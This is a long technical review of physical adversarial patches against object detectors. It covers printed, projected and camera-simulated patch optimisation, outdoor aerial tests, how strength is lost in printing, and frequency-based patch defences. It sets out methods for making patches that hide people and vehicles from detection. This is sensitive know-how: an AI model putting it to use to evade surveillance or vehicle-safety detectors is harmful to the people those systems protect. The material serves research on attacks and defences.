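The colour adjustments were fitted to photographs of prints, so they probably include some of the printer's average error too. But an overall change in saturation or contrast can't describe the printer's gamut, because some colours print correctly and others don't.

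### A simulated camera set to weaken the patch

A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. The usual software for this doesn't provide gradients, so in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. They used 2,270 examples from a camera-processing simulator. Six settings control the network's colour, tone and noise reduction.

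They also let the simulated camera work against the patch. The optimisation alternates between 20 steps that improve the patch and 20 steps that change the camera settings to weaken it:

$$\min_p\ \max_{\Theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\Theta(p)\big)$$

where $f_\Theta$ is the network with settings $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss after the processed patch has been pasted into an image. EOT would average the loss over random settings, whereas this method prepares the patch for the worst settings it can find.

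Wei and colleagues printed one patch for each version of the method and used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying it, taking 20 pictures with each device. The table gives success rates against YOLOv5.

| Simulated camera during optimisation | Average | Least affected camera | Most affected camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 55% | 85% |
| Random settings | 68.3% | 50% | 80% |
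| Worst-case settings | 95.8% | 90% | 100% |

Random settings didn't help, but worst-case settings raised the average by about 26 points and reduced the differences between cameras. Each version had only one patch, so part of that gain could be luck in the optimisation.

The worst-case patch was also stronger when pasted into image files without camera processing. The detector's average precision was 52.8% with the patch made without a simulated camera, 45.5% with the patch made using random camera settings, and 37.7% with the patch made using worst-case settings. Some of the physical improvement may therefore come from a generally stronger patch, as with total variation in Woo and Lee's digital tests.

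Another result from Wei and colleagues suggests that fine detail wasn't the weak point. When they compressed the photographs with JPEG, which removes mostly fine detail, the success rates of the two weaker patches rose to about 90%. This probably wasn't just because compression made people harder to detect, since it had almost no effect on the detector's precision for unpatched people in image files.

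The simulated camera doesn't replace the colour penalty. Wei and colleagues kept the non-printability score because their network models what happens after the patch is printed. The network leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Exposure alone can defeat a patch, as Schack and colleagues found when they brightened a room until the camera's image clipped.

Another weakness is that the network processes the patch file before the program shrinks the result and pastes it into the scene. A real camera reduces noise after distance has shrunk the patch, so a filter a few pixels wide covers far more texels. The simulation therefore probably underestimates how much detail noise reduction removes from a distant patch.

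### Printing the patch at every step

An attacker can avoid errors in the simulation by printing the patch, photographing it and calculating the loss from the photograph. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate a gradient through a real printer and camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, get around this with a straight-through estimator, which gives the model

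$$\tilde p=p+\operatorname{sg}\big[d(p)-p\big]$$

Here $p$ is the image file, $d(p)$ is the photograph of its print, and $\operatorname{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The value of $\tilde p$ is the photograph, so the loss includes every real distortion, but the gradient passes back to the file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This works if brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph.

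They tested the method by changing whole images very slightly. They printed six pictures on an office laser printer, photographed the page with a phone and classified the cropped pictures with ResNet-50. Without an attack, the model got five of six right. The table shows how many it got right after PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

| Attack | Correct in the image file | Correct in the photograph |
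|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Straight-through | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The straight-through attack worked better than the ordinary attack when printed and worse as a digital file, as expected, since its loss was calculated on photographs. With limits of 8 and 16 levels, it again left no correct answers in the photographs, while the ordinary attack left three and two, respectively. But the test used only six images, and the photographs came from the same printer and phone that Xu and colleagues had used in the optimisation.

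Each attack needed 13 prints, one of the random starting pattern and one after each of 12 steps. Universal patches often need thousands of steps, so printing at every step would be impractical. Xu and colleagues therefore tested patches only in the driving simulator CARLA, whose realistic graphics replaced the printer and camera. They computed the gradient through a simple perspective warp instead of those graphics.

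Over 20 scenes, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 43.3% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place, 38.7% with an unrestricted patch optimised without the straight-through method, and zero with a patch optimised using it. This shows that an approximate gradient can work with a complicated renderer, but it isn't evidence about ink or a real lens.

The approximation is least reliable for fine detail. If the cropped photograph is misaligned with the file by one pixel, stripes that repeat every two pixels are reversed, with each light stripe in the photograph lined up with a dark one in the file, so the gradient pushes each texel the wrong way. The same misalignment hardly affects stripes that repeat every 28 pixels. Xu and colleagues name misalignment as a possible reason why their printed attacks remained weaker than digital ones.

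Colours outside the printer's gamut cause a different problem. The gradient may push a green to become more vivid than the printer can produce. Because the loss is calculated from the photograph, this change doesn't improve the attack, but it wastes some optimisation steps.

### Projecting the patch at every step

A projector makes such a loop fast enough for a full optimisation. Biton and colleagues project the patch onto the object, photograph the scene, update the patch using the photograph and project it again. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in four objects when the team used DPatch, which has no smoothness or colour penalty.

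| Object | Printed patch | Projected patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The projected patches were far more effective than the printed ones, so an attack without either penalty can work in the physical world if the optimisation uses real photographs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of optimising on photographs, because it also replaces paper with a bright light that spills beyond the patch. In a test on a potted plant with Faster R-CNN, confidence was 0.96 with a printed patch, 0.78 with the digital one and 0.56 with a projected one. The projected patch lowered confidence more than even the digital one, so avoiding the losses from printing can't be the whole explanation. Biton and colleagues compared the projected patches with the bare object, but a projection of random colours at the same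 brightness would have been a better control.

The method's success depends heavily on the surface. On white, light grey and yellow cups, the attack reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence by 100%, compared with 78% on a green cup, 46% on an orange one and 45% on a blue one. A projector can only add light, and a blue cup absorbs most of the red light that reaches it, so each surface has its own limited gamut. The optimisation takes this into account automatically but can't produce colours that the surface doesn't reflect.

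Biton and colleagues also made 81 runs with a small car, varying the projector, room light, distance and angle. The median fall in confidence was 7% with an 1,800-lumen projector, 9% with 3,000 lumens and 30% with 6,000 lumens. The fall shrank from 13% with room light at 100 lux to 9% at 400 lux, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All the room light levels tested are typical of indoor lighting, and daylight can be more than a hundred times brighter.

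Distance had the largest effect, and the patch unexpectedly worked better from farther away. The median fall was under 1% at half a metre, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond that, the detector couldn't find the small car even without a patch, so at 1.5 m the car may already have been so hard to detect that a small disturbance from the projector was enough.

A patch optimised in one scene can also become specific to the camera's position. When Biton and colleagues used a camera with two lenses and took the higher score, confidence in the car was 0.59, compared with 0.16 for a single lens. Outdoors, the method reduced YOLOv4's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to zero and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39, but the scores fluctuated during the optimisation because the scene kept changing. The method also needs a clear line of sight to a stationary object with a solid surface, so a printed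 patch is the better choice for a moving car or a bicycle.

### Which penalties remain useful

A penalty becomes redundant only when the optimisation includes the printer or camera degradation that the penalty was meant to prevent.

| Included in the optimisation | Smoothness penalty | Colour penalty | Main errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts and rotations | Still useful | Still needed | Printed colours, lens blur |
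| Random colour and lighting | Still needed | Less important if the ranges cover the printer's errors | Blur, colours that merge in print |
| Measured palette with a print chain | Still needed | Mostly redundant | Ink spread, lighting outside the simulated range |
| Fitted distance and camera model | Probably redundant at the fitted distances | Still useful | Colours outside the gamut |
| Simulated camera processing | Not established | Still needed | Printing, exposure |
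| Real prints or projections | Redundant | Redundant | New viewpoints, lighting and surfaces |

A smoothness penalty is also safer than a simulation when the attacker is wrong about the camera. The penalty may remove some detail that would have helped, but most cameras can record the broad shapes it leaves. A simulation that is too sharp lets the attack depend on detail that the real camera will lose. For example, if an attacker simulates the roof patch of Shrestha and colleagues at 0.056 m per pixel, stripes that repeat every 18 texels reach the model and can contribute to the attack. From a height of 60 m, the finest period the camera can record is about 22 texels, so the photograph loses those stripes. A moderate smoothness penalty would have favoured broader shapes.

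## How much attack strength is lost between the file and the printed patch?

A constraint on smoothness or colour is worth using if it saves more attack strength on paper than it costs in the file. Let $D$ be a patch's success rate in the image file, $P$ its success rate once printed and photographed, and $L=D-P$ the loss between the two. With $u$ for an unconstrained patch and $c$ for a constrained one, the constraint's benefit on paper is

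$$P_c-P_u=(L_u-L_c)-(D_u-D_c)$$

Constraining a patch strengthens the printed attack if it reduces the loss from printing by more than it reduces digital success. Suppose an unconstrained patch succeeds 80% of the time in the file and 30% on paper, while a constrained one succeeds 60% and 45% of the time. The constraint lowers digital success by 20 points but cuts the printing loss from 50 points to 15, so printed success rises by 15 points. Few experiments measure all four rates.

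### What the constraints cost in the file

Shrestha and colleagues defined five levels of constraint, each adding one restriction to the last. At level 0 every texel varies freely. Level 1 blurs away detail too fine for the camera, level 2 adds the edge-aware smoothness penalty, and level 3 adds the palette. Level 4 also keeps the patch close to an existing cargo decal.

They compared the two ends of this scale, levels 0 and 4, using patches 1.2 m across, with the same training images and 3,000 optimisation steps each. The number of free values fell from 196,608 to 378, and the success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

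The constrained patch started with little strength and lost nearly all of it. A plain grey square 2.0 m across reached 8.2% against the same model, so covering part of the roof may explain much of the smaller patch's 4.2%. Level 4 also makes the patch look like an ordinary decal, which helps to disguise it but isn't needed for printing. Only the two ends of the scale can be compared, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the disguise.

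A second pair of patches, 2.0 m across, had much higher success rates. Seen from almost directly overhead, the unconstrained patch succeeded 55.5% of the time and the level 4 patch 22.3%. The constraints weren't the only difference, because the level 4 patch also had 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 and used a different block size for its design. The extra steps should have favoured the level 4 patch, so the result is credible evidence that the constraints reduce attack strength, but not of how much they reduce it.

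The measured loss of attack strength from printability constraints also seems to depend on how long the optimisation runs. After 1,000 steps, an unconstrained 2.0 m patch succeeded on 17.1% of a subset of 368 views and a level 4 patch on 14.7%, a difference of about nine views. After 3,000 steps, the rates on the full test set were 26.5% for an unconstrained patch and 12.7% for a printable one. The two comparisons use different test images, and the printable patch in the second also had to attack a detector. Still, an unconstrained patch probably keeps improving after a constrained one has stopped, so a short experiment would underestimate the loss.

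### The cost of serving many scenes

Constraints other than printability also weaken a patch. Shrestha and colleagues had optimised a separate unconstrained patch for each of 24 aerial frames, and they also made single-frame patches for those frames that met all the level 4 constraints. The last column gives the share of vehicle pixels that the attack removed outside the patch area.

| Patch | Frames on which the model failed | Vehicle pixels removed outside the patch |
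|---|---|---|
| Single-frame, unconstrained | 24 of 24 | 47.0% |
| Single-frame, printable | 24 of 24 | 26.2% |
| Universal, unconstrained | 14 of 24 | 6.5% |
| Universal, printable | 10 of 24 | 3.0% |

Single-frame patches succeeded every time, with or without the printability constraints, so their success rate can't measure how much the constraints weakened them. The constraints roughly halved the number of pixels affected outside the patch, for both single-frame and universal patches. Requiring one patch to work on every vehicle cut that number by a factor of seven without the constraints and nearly nine with them.

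A single-frame patch has an unfair advantage because it is scored on the same image it was optimised on, and these patches also did not go through the random transformations or the simulated printer. The 24 frames show only two pickup trucks, and the test covers one model. But a gap this large makes it risky to compare a printable universal patch from one paper with a single-frame patch from another and attribute the difference to printing.

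On the full test set, the universal printable patch removed 11.1% of the visible vehicle pixels beneath it and 1.9% of those elsewhere. To check whether the loss function was the cause, Shrestha and colleagues rewarded the optimiser only for pixels outside the patch. The share removed there stayed at 1.9%, and the success rate on the 368-view subset fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

### Printed patches above a street and a car park

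*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early outdoor test of an aerial attack, which is still the most informative one on the loss in printing. The researchers tried to hide cars from YOLOv3 with a poster on the roof or with three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around the car. They optimised the patches on pictures of the planned test sites, with smoothness and colour penalties and random changes in size, rotation and lighting. Then they printed the patches on coated paper and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m above a street and from a drone 60 m above a car park.

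Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiments in 2026, but their results for printed patches come from Du and colleagues. The table's caption cites them, and the scores and frame counts are identical, so the two papers report the same outdoor experiment.

Woo and Lee found that, in the image file, the strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. The table gives the corresponding figures from Du and colleagues, who printed their patches. Each figure for a printed patch is the reduction for one car under one set of conditions, except in the first row, which gives the range of six such reductions.

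| Place and patch | Optimised, in the file | Random pattern, in the file | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, strips | 81% | 22% | 57%, 25% |
| Car park, roof | 88% | 51% | 79%, 49%, 25% |

On the street, the roof patch lost no measurable strength from printing. Its average reduction over the six conditions was 73%, slightly more than in the file. The strips lost about half their effect. On the two cars that Du and colleagues filmed with both designs, parked in sunlight, the roof patch achieved reductions of 75% and 72%, compared with 57% and 25% for the strips.

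Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. That fits the results, though nobody tested it by moving the strips. Loss of fine detail is a less likely cause, because the texels were larger on the strips (8 mm) than on the roof poster (about 6 × 5 mm).

The car park results are harder to interpret. The three printed patches lowered objectness by 51% on average, the same as a random pattern did when tested digitally. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so it is unclear how much the optimised design contributed. The car and the lighting also changed together. The best result came from a blue car in the shade, which the detector had scored lower even without a patch, and the two weaker results came from cars in the sun.

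A car can still be detected after its objectness score falls. If the score starts at 0.9, a 25% reduction leaves it at about 0.68, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. There is also less evidence than the number of frames suggests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The 4,699 street frames with patches amount to about three minutes of video, and the 1,084 car park frames to 43 seconds.

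The digital and printed figures aren't quite the same measure, so small differences between the columns mean little. In the digital test, the researchers could score the same picture with and without the patch, but outdoors they had to compare average scores from separate videos.

### Training for bad weather

Both teams also tried simulating rain, snow, fog, autumn colours and changes in sunlight while optimising the patches. This weakened the patches, as measured by objectness, even on test images with the same simulated weather. Weather training reduced the effect of Woo and Lee's roof patch from 72.59% to 53.76% on ordinary images and from 64.09% to 54.44% on images with simulated weather. They think that strong weather effects partly hide the patch and make the gradients less consistent from one step to the next.

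However, their own table shows that the weather-trained patch was the stronger attack when measured by the detector's mean average precision, which was lower with that patch in all six comparisons. For the strips on ordinary images, it was 4.93% with the weather-trained patch, 7.46% with the patch trained without weather, and 56.22% with no patch. Average precision also falls when a patch creates false boxes or shifts the correct ones, so it can change differently from objectness. Du and colleagues had found weather training worse by both measures. They printed only patches trained without it, so its value outdoors is unknown.

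### A failed test in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, were much more sceptical than Du's team. They fixed printed patches to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Californian desert, and filmed it by drone, mostly from about 120 m. The patches were meant to fill the picture with false detections and suppress real ones nearby. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

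The same kind of patch had worked very well in the file. On pictures of a military vehicle, the larger patch reduced the mean average precision of one of the four versions of Faster R-CNN from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch left it at 0.71. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The model still found nearly all the vehicles, but it also drew so many false boxes that its precision collapsed.

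Two checks narrowed down the cause. Hartnett and colleagues digitally pasted a patch into the desert footage and it worked, so the unfamiliar scene wasn't enough to defeat it. The ink hadn't destroyed the pattern either, because the model detected many false objects when they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone. But their control for the phone test was a white wall, and any busy print might have produced some false detections.

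They suspect the problem was scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide, equivalent to 48 m on the ground in the satellite images used to optimise it, but they printed it 1.2 m wide. If the drone's camera had the 84° field of view that Shrestha's team simulated, the print would have been about 11 pixels wide in the video. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size stopped the attack.

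All but one of the patches were optimised without random resizing. The exception was resized to between half and twice its normal width, far short of the roughly fifteenfold reduction in that estimate. Hartnett and colleagues also describe no smoothness or colour penalty. Their result is good evidence that a patch optimised for one size can fail completely at another, but weak evidence about patches designed for printing.

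The penalties may not be why Du's attack succeeded where this one failed. Du's team also filmed from a third to half the height, matched the patch's digital size to its printed size and optimised on pictures of the test site. Any of these could explain the difference.

### How to read zero successes

In 21 photographs, the printed decal used by Shrestha and colleagues failed to hide their die-cast vehicles from RetinaNet. They had photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position. Three further pairs of photographs fell outside the simulated range of heights.

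If the true success rate is $p$ and the photographs are independent, each attack fails with probability $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which so poor a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_{\max})^{21}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133$$

If the true success rate were above 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in 21 trials would be less than 5%. Shrestha and colleagues compare this result with a simulated success rate of 12.1%, at which the chance of 21 failures is $0.879^{21}$, or 6.7%. The result is unlikely at that rate, but 6.7% is above the usual 5% threshold for excluding it. Three more independent failures would have brought the chance below 5%.

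The photographs weren't really independent, however, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, with three kinds of lighting at each. If the three attacks at a position always succeed or fail together, there are effectively seven trials and the bound rises to 35%. Seven failures would then be unsurprising at a true success rate of 12.1%, since they would happen about 41% of the time.

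The comparison also requires a simulated rate for the right model, but Shrestha and colleagues don't specify which model the 12.1% belongs to. It is more than twice RetinaNet's simulated rate. Simulated success against SegFormer-B0 also varied with viewing angle, falling from 28.9% within 10° of directly overhead to zero beyond 60°, so an average over all angles would poorly predict success in photographs taken from overhead.

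They did see one success, in which the detector's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356, at a distance corresponding to a height below the simulated range. They excluded this and two other close photographs because of their height, which is reasonable because the bound applies only to the simulated range. Including the success and the other excluded pair in which the detector had found the unpatched vehicle would raise the bound to about 19%.

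Within the range, the decal lowered the detector's score by only 0.024 on average, or 0.003 with one camera position excluded. The researchers had also hoped to test segmentation, where the simulated attack was much stronger. But the segmentation model found the unpatched vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs, so the printed test did not cover the attack's best results.

Shrestha and colleagues say their result agrees with those of Hartnett's team and of Woo and Lee. The comparison with Woo and Lee is weak, because Du and colleagues concluded from the printed scores in that paper that the attack works outdoors.

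### What the control leaves of the success rate

Shrestha and colleagues use a plain decal of the same size as their control and subtract its success rate:

$$\text{net}=\text{ASR}_{\text{patch}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

In the first run, the plain decal accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the raw success rate on the four detectors. A printed test in which a detector failed 5% of the time would therefore be easy to mistake for a successful attack.

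The choice of control can change the result as much as the patch does. Against SegFormer-B0, the plain decal had a success rate of only 0.1%, while the grey square reached 8.2%. One reason may be that the decal's cargo design looks like part of a vehicle. On the box truck, the decal increased the overlap between the model's prediction and the true outline by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.085 for the grey square. The printable patch's success rate of 12.7% is 12.6 points above the decal's but only 4.5 above the grey square's. The unconstrained patch's 26.5% is 18.3 points above the grey square's. The printable patch is about half as strong as the unconstrained one by raw success rate, and a quarter as strong after subtracting the grey square's rate from both.

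Some detectors also tolerate having objects covered better than others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) put patches of random noise on aircraft, treating each detector's results on unpatched images as 100% average precision. Noise reduced average precision to 94% for YOLOv2 and 76% for SSD, while patches optimised for those detectors reduced it to 6% and 25%. For a detector based on Swin Transformer, noise reduced it to 89% and an optimised patch to 74%, so covering the aircraft accounts for about two fifths of the drop caused by the optimised patch.

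A patch needs this control even when it lies beside its target. In digital tests, Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee each found that random strips on the ground lowered the objectness of the cars between them by about a fifth. Lian and colleagues saw no need for the control when their patch lay beside the aircraft, because the patch didn't cover any of it.

### The missing printed baseline

Testing whether a constraint helps a printed patch requires printing another patch made without it. Most studies leave out at least one of the four tests in the opening equation.

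| Study | Unconstrained, in the file | Constrained, in the file | Unconstrained, printed | Constrained, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Woo and Lee | Without smoothing only | Yes | No | Du's results |
| Du and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biton and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Woo and Lee tested their smoothness sweep only digitally, so it can't show how much printing loss a moderate penalty avoids. Biton's team printed patches made without penalties, but had no penalized ones to compare them with. A penalized patch might have kept more of its effect when printed, or it might already have had little effect in the file.

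The eyeglass experiments of Singh and colleagues come closer to a full comparison for smoothness. In them, 36% of attacks survived printing with an ordinary total variation penalty, and 30% survived without it. The success rate of printed attacks is the digital success rate multiplied by the survival rate, so the penalty increases printed success only if it lowers digital success by less than a sixth.

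Testing patches on screens makes such comparisons easier but doesn't involve ink, so the phone tests by Leonenkova and colleagues and the monitor tests by Bagley and colleagues can't show how a colour penalty affects a printed patch. Bagley's team also criticise physical tests that report isolated successes or count successful video frames in ways that don't allow a fair comparison.

Photographing more scenes helps only if they differ in ways that change the patch's effect. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a finished patch's effect depends on the camera's path, the target's pose, the distance and the surroundings, and proposes testing one fixed patch across controlled views of a reconstructed real scene. This would help match the viewing conditions for constrained and unconstrained patches, but the patches would still need to be printed on a real printer.

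A direct test with printed patches would be simple but laborious. Researchers would print a constrained patch, an unconstrained one and an unoptimised control on the same machine, then photograph them in turn from the same positions. By a standard calculation, they would need about 200 independent photographs of each patch to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one. They would also need several patches of each kind, made from different random seeds, because a single pair could differ by chance.

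## Does high-frequency noise help defenders find a patch?

A patch often contains more fine detail than the scene around it, so a defender can search an image for regions with unusually strong contrast between neighbouring pixels and blur them or black them out before the model receives the image. This doesn't require retraining the model or collecting examples of patches. The defence fails if ordinary objects contain as much detail as the patch, or if an attack can work without fine detail.

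### Two early methods

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built an early defence of this kind. For each pixel, it measures the same combined vertical and horizontal difference that total variation adds up, and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1. It then averages them over overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels and discards every window whose average is 0.1 or lower, so isolated edges mostly don't count. The last step is

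$$\hat x=x\odot(1-\lambda g)$$

where $g$ is the map of remaining differences and $\lambda g$ can't exceed 1. Despite its name, the method darkens pixels. With $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel with $g=0.2$ keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black.

The classifier Inception v3 labelled 75.6% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures correctly. A noise patch covering 2% of each picture cut that to 11.0%, and the defence raised it back to 70.9%. JPEG compression strong enough to reduce accuracy on clean pictures by about as much as the defence did raised it only to 45.0%.

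Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack that took their defence into account. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88% against the undefended model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats their conclusion that their defence resisted this attack better than any comparable defence. But the attack left the defence out of its gradient calculation. When Chiang, Ni and colleagues included the defence in that calculation, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), accuracy with a patch of the same size fell from 78% to 14%.

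*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) uses the discrete cosine transform to search for fine detail. Its program slides a window of 8 × 8 pixels across the image and adds up the strengths of the 16 components that capture fine detail both horizontally and vertically. The outlines of real objects can also score highly, so the program ignores windows where a depth map, which records the distance to each point, shows an edge. A flat print has no depth edges inside it. The program then finds the largest high-scoring area and blacks it out if it is big enough and roughly rectangular.

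The experiment used the CARLA simulator, which supplies the depth map that an ordinary camera lacks. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision was 44.7% without a patch and 19.3% with one. The frequency test raised the score with a patch to 33.7% when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Against one of two attacks designed with the defence in mind, the score was 18.3%, slightly worse than with no defence.

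Two colour tests, one for varied and highly saturated hues and one for colours rare in the training images, kept precision at 38.0% or more against both informed attacks. Most of the protection against those attacks therefore depended on colour. Printing dulls vivid colours, so it would probably weaken that clue.

### Searching at several scales

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues turned their wavelet measurements of patches into a defence called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For a block with values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it computes

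$$D=\tfrac12\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2+(c+d-a-b)^2+(a+d-b-c)^2}$$

The three terms measure contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. $D$ is 0 for a flat block and 1 for a black and white checkerboard. ASD averages $D$ over 3 × 3 neighbouring blocks and flags the area if the average exceeds a threshold. A single vertical edge passes through three of the nine blocks, so to be flagged it needs three times as much contrast as a pattern that fills all nine.

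ASD repeats this with blocks twice and four times as wide, then blurs every area flagged at any scale. At the coarser scales, it may also blur the outline of a small, distant person. To avoid missing that person, ASD runs the detector on the original image and on three blurred versions, made using one, two and three scales, then merges the results.

An attacker could try to stay under the threshold with a faint pattern, so Zhang and colleagues combine ASD with an adversarially trained detector, which resists small changes to pixels. They prove that small changes always give small values of $D$, but this doesn't support their inference that a pattern with small values of $D$ must be a small change. A patch of one flat colour can change every pixel beneath it by a large amount, yet $D$ is zero everywhere inside its border. The proof therefore doesn't cover smooth patches, and the support for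 ASD comes from its experiments.

They tested it on four attacks that hide people. One puts a flat patch on the person, following Thys and colleagues, and another puts a larger patch on a T-shirt that creases. The other two cover the clothes entirely, with either a repeating texture or a four-colour camouflage pattern. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision when the attacker knows the defence. For ASD, Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of informed attack and reported the most damaging one.

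| Defence | No attack | Flat patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 95.9% | 24.8% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| ASD | 96.3% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial training | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial training and ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

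ASD alone helped a lot against patches but left almost everyone in camouflage undetected. The combination was much stronger than either part. The ordinary detector did worse against both patches with local gradients smoothing than with no defence.

Fine detail accounts for much, but not all, of ASD's benefit. With the adversarially trained detector, using ASD at the finest scale alone raised average precision against the flat patch by 20 points, to 75.7%. The coarser scales and the merging step added another 12 points. Contrast at the coarser scales should also survive printing and a distant camera better than fine detail does. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues use this coarser contrast by blurring the image before they search it, since many natural textures fade when blurred while patches tend to keep abrupt blocks of colour.

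ASD did not measurably worsen detection on clean pictures of pedestrians. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with many kinds of object, a stricter measure of precision fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, mostly because the detector runs four times.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their defences on videos of people wearing printed versions of the two clothing patterns, which the attackers had designed against an undefended detector. The combined defence reached 100% on both patterns, but adversarial training alone reached 99% and 100%. ASD alone raised precision from 0.2% to 85.9% on the repeating texture, but only from 5.9% to 19.0% on the camouflage. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that a frequency test can find printed camouflage.

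### Comparison with other defences

Most papers on defences choose their own patches and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on a common set of 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. Their study predates ASD, and the most similar defence they tested is local gradients smoothing. The table shows the average precision in detecting people, averaged over the detectors, for five of the defences. The attackers did not take the defences into account.

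| Defence | What it searches for | With patches | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | 92.7% |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.5% | 89.4% |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | Areas resembling known patches | 75.9% | 92.7% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Strong contrast between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 86.6% |
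| Jedi | High entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values | 58.9% | 87.9% |

Local gradients smoothing came fourth of the nine defences in this comparison, but it harmed clean images more than all but one of the others. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the team replaced the method's darkening step with the filling they used for other defences. They considered darkening too weak to remove most current patches, which are trained with a smoothness penalty. The 71.6% therefore measures how well the method locates patches, not how well the original defence works.

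Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone at distances of 3 to 9 m. Local gradients smoothing and NAPGuard removed the printed patches effectively, so enough contrast can survive printing for a defender to use. PAD, which had done well on digital patches, did worse than many of the other defenses because it often mistook people for patches.

### Smooth and natural-looking patches

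A smoother patch might escape defenders who search for noise, but a smoothness penalty alone doesn't guarantee it. Zheng and colleagues include one such penalty, total variation, in their general formula for making patches, and local gradients smoothing still located many of the patches. Evidently, smoothed patches keep enough strong edges to be detected.

Removing patches is a separate problem from finding them. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues tested local gradients smoothing on the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues. Faster R-CNN's precision was 57.2% with the defence and 57.9% without it. If they kept the defence's original darkening step, this result supports Zheng's decision to replace that step.

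Natural-looking patches are harder for most defences to handle. NAPGuard raised average precision from 36.6% to 79.2% against a conventional patch made with the T-SEA method, from 73.5% to 81.3% against a patch from a GAN, and from 71.2% to 74.0% against one from a diffusion model. The gains are smaller partly because natural-looking patches do less damage, which leaves a defence less to repair. But NAPGuard also recovered a smaller share of the loss. Relative to the 92.7% average on clean images, it recovered about three quarters of the loss from the T-SEA patch, two fifths from the GAN patch and an eighth from the diffusion patch.

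Zheng and colleagues found little difference between natural-looking and conventional patches at high frequencies. They argue that defences struggle with natural-looking patches because of how the defences learn, rather than because these patches have less conspicuous high frequencies, which is the usual explanation. They compared sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is small when a neural network extracts similar features from both sets. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the conventional sets were 57 to 75 apart from one another, while the natural-looking sets were 149 to 173 away from them. Although the natural-looking patches may look ordinary to a person, they were also further from clean images than the conventional patches were.

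A defence trained mainly on conventional patches could therefore miss diffusion patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their larger collection, its precision against diffusion patches rose from 71.4% to 85.7%. The collection included diffusion patches, so the result shows that a defence can learn to find them, but it doesn't show that the defence would detect a new style of patch.

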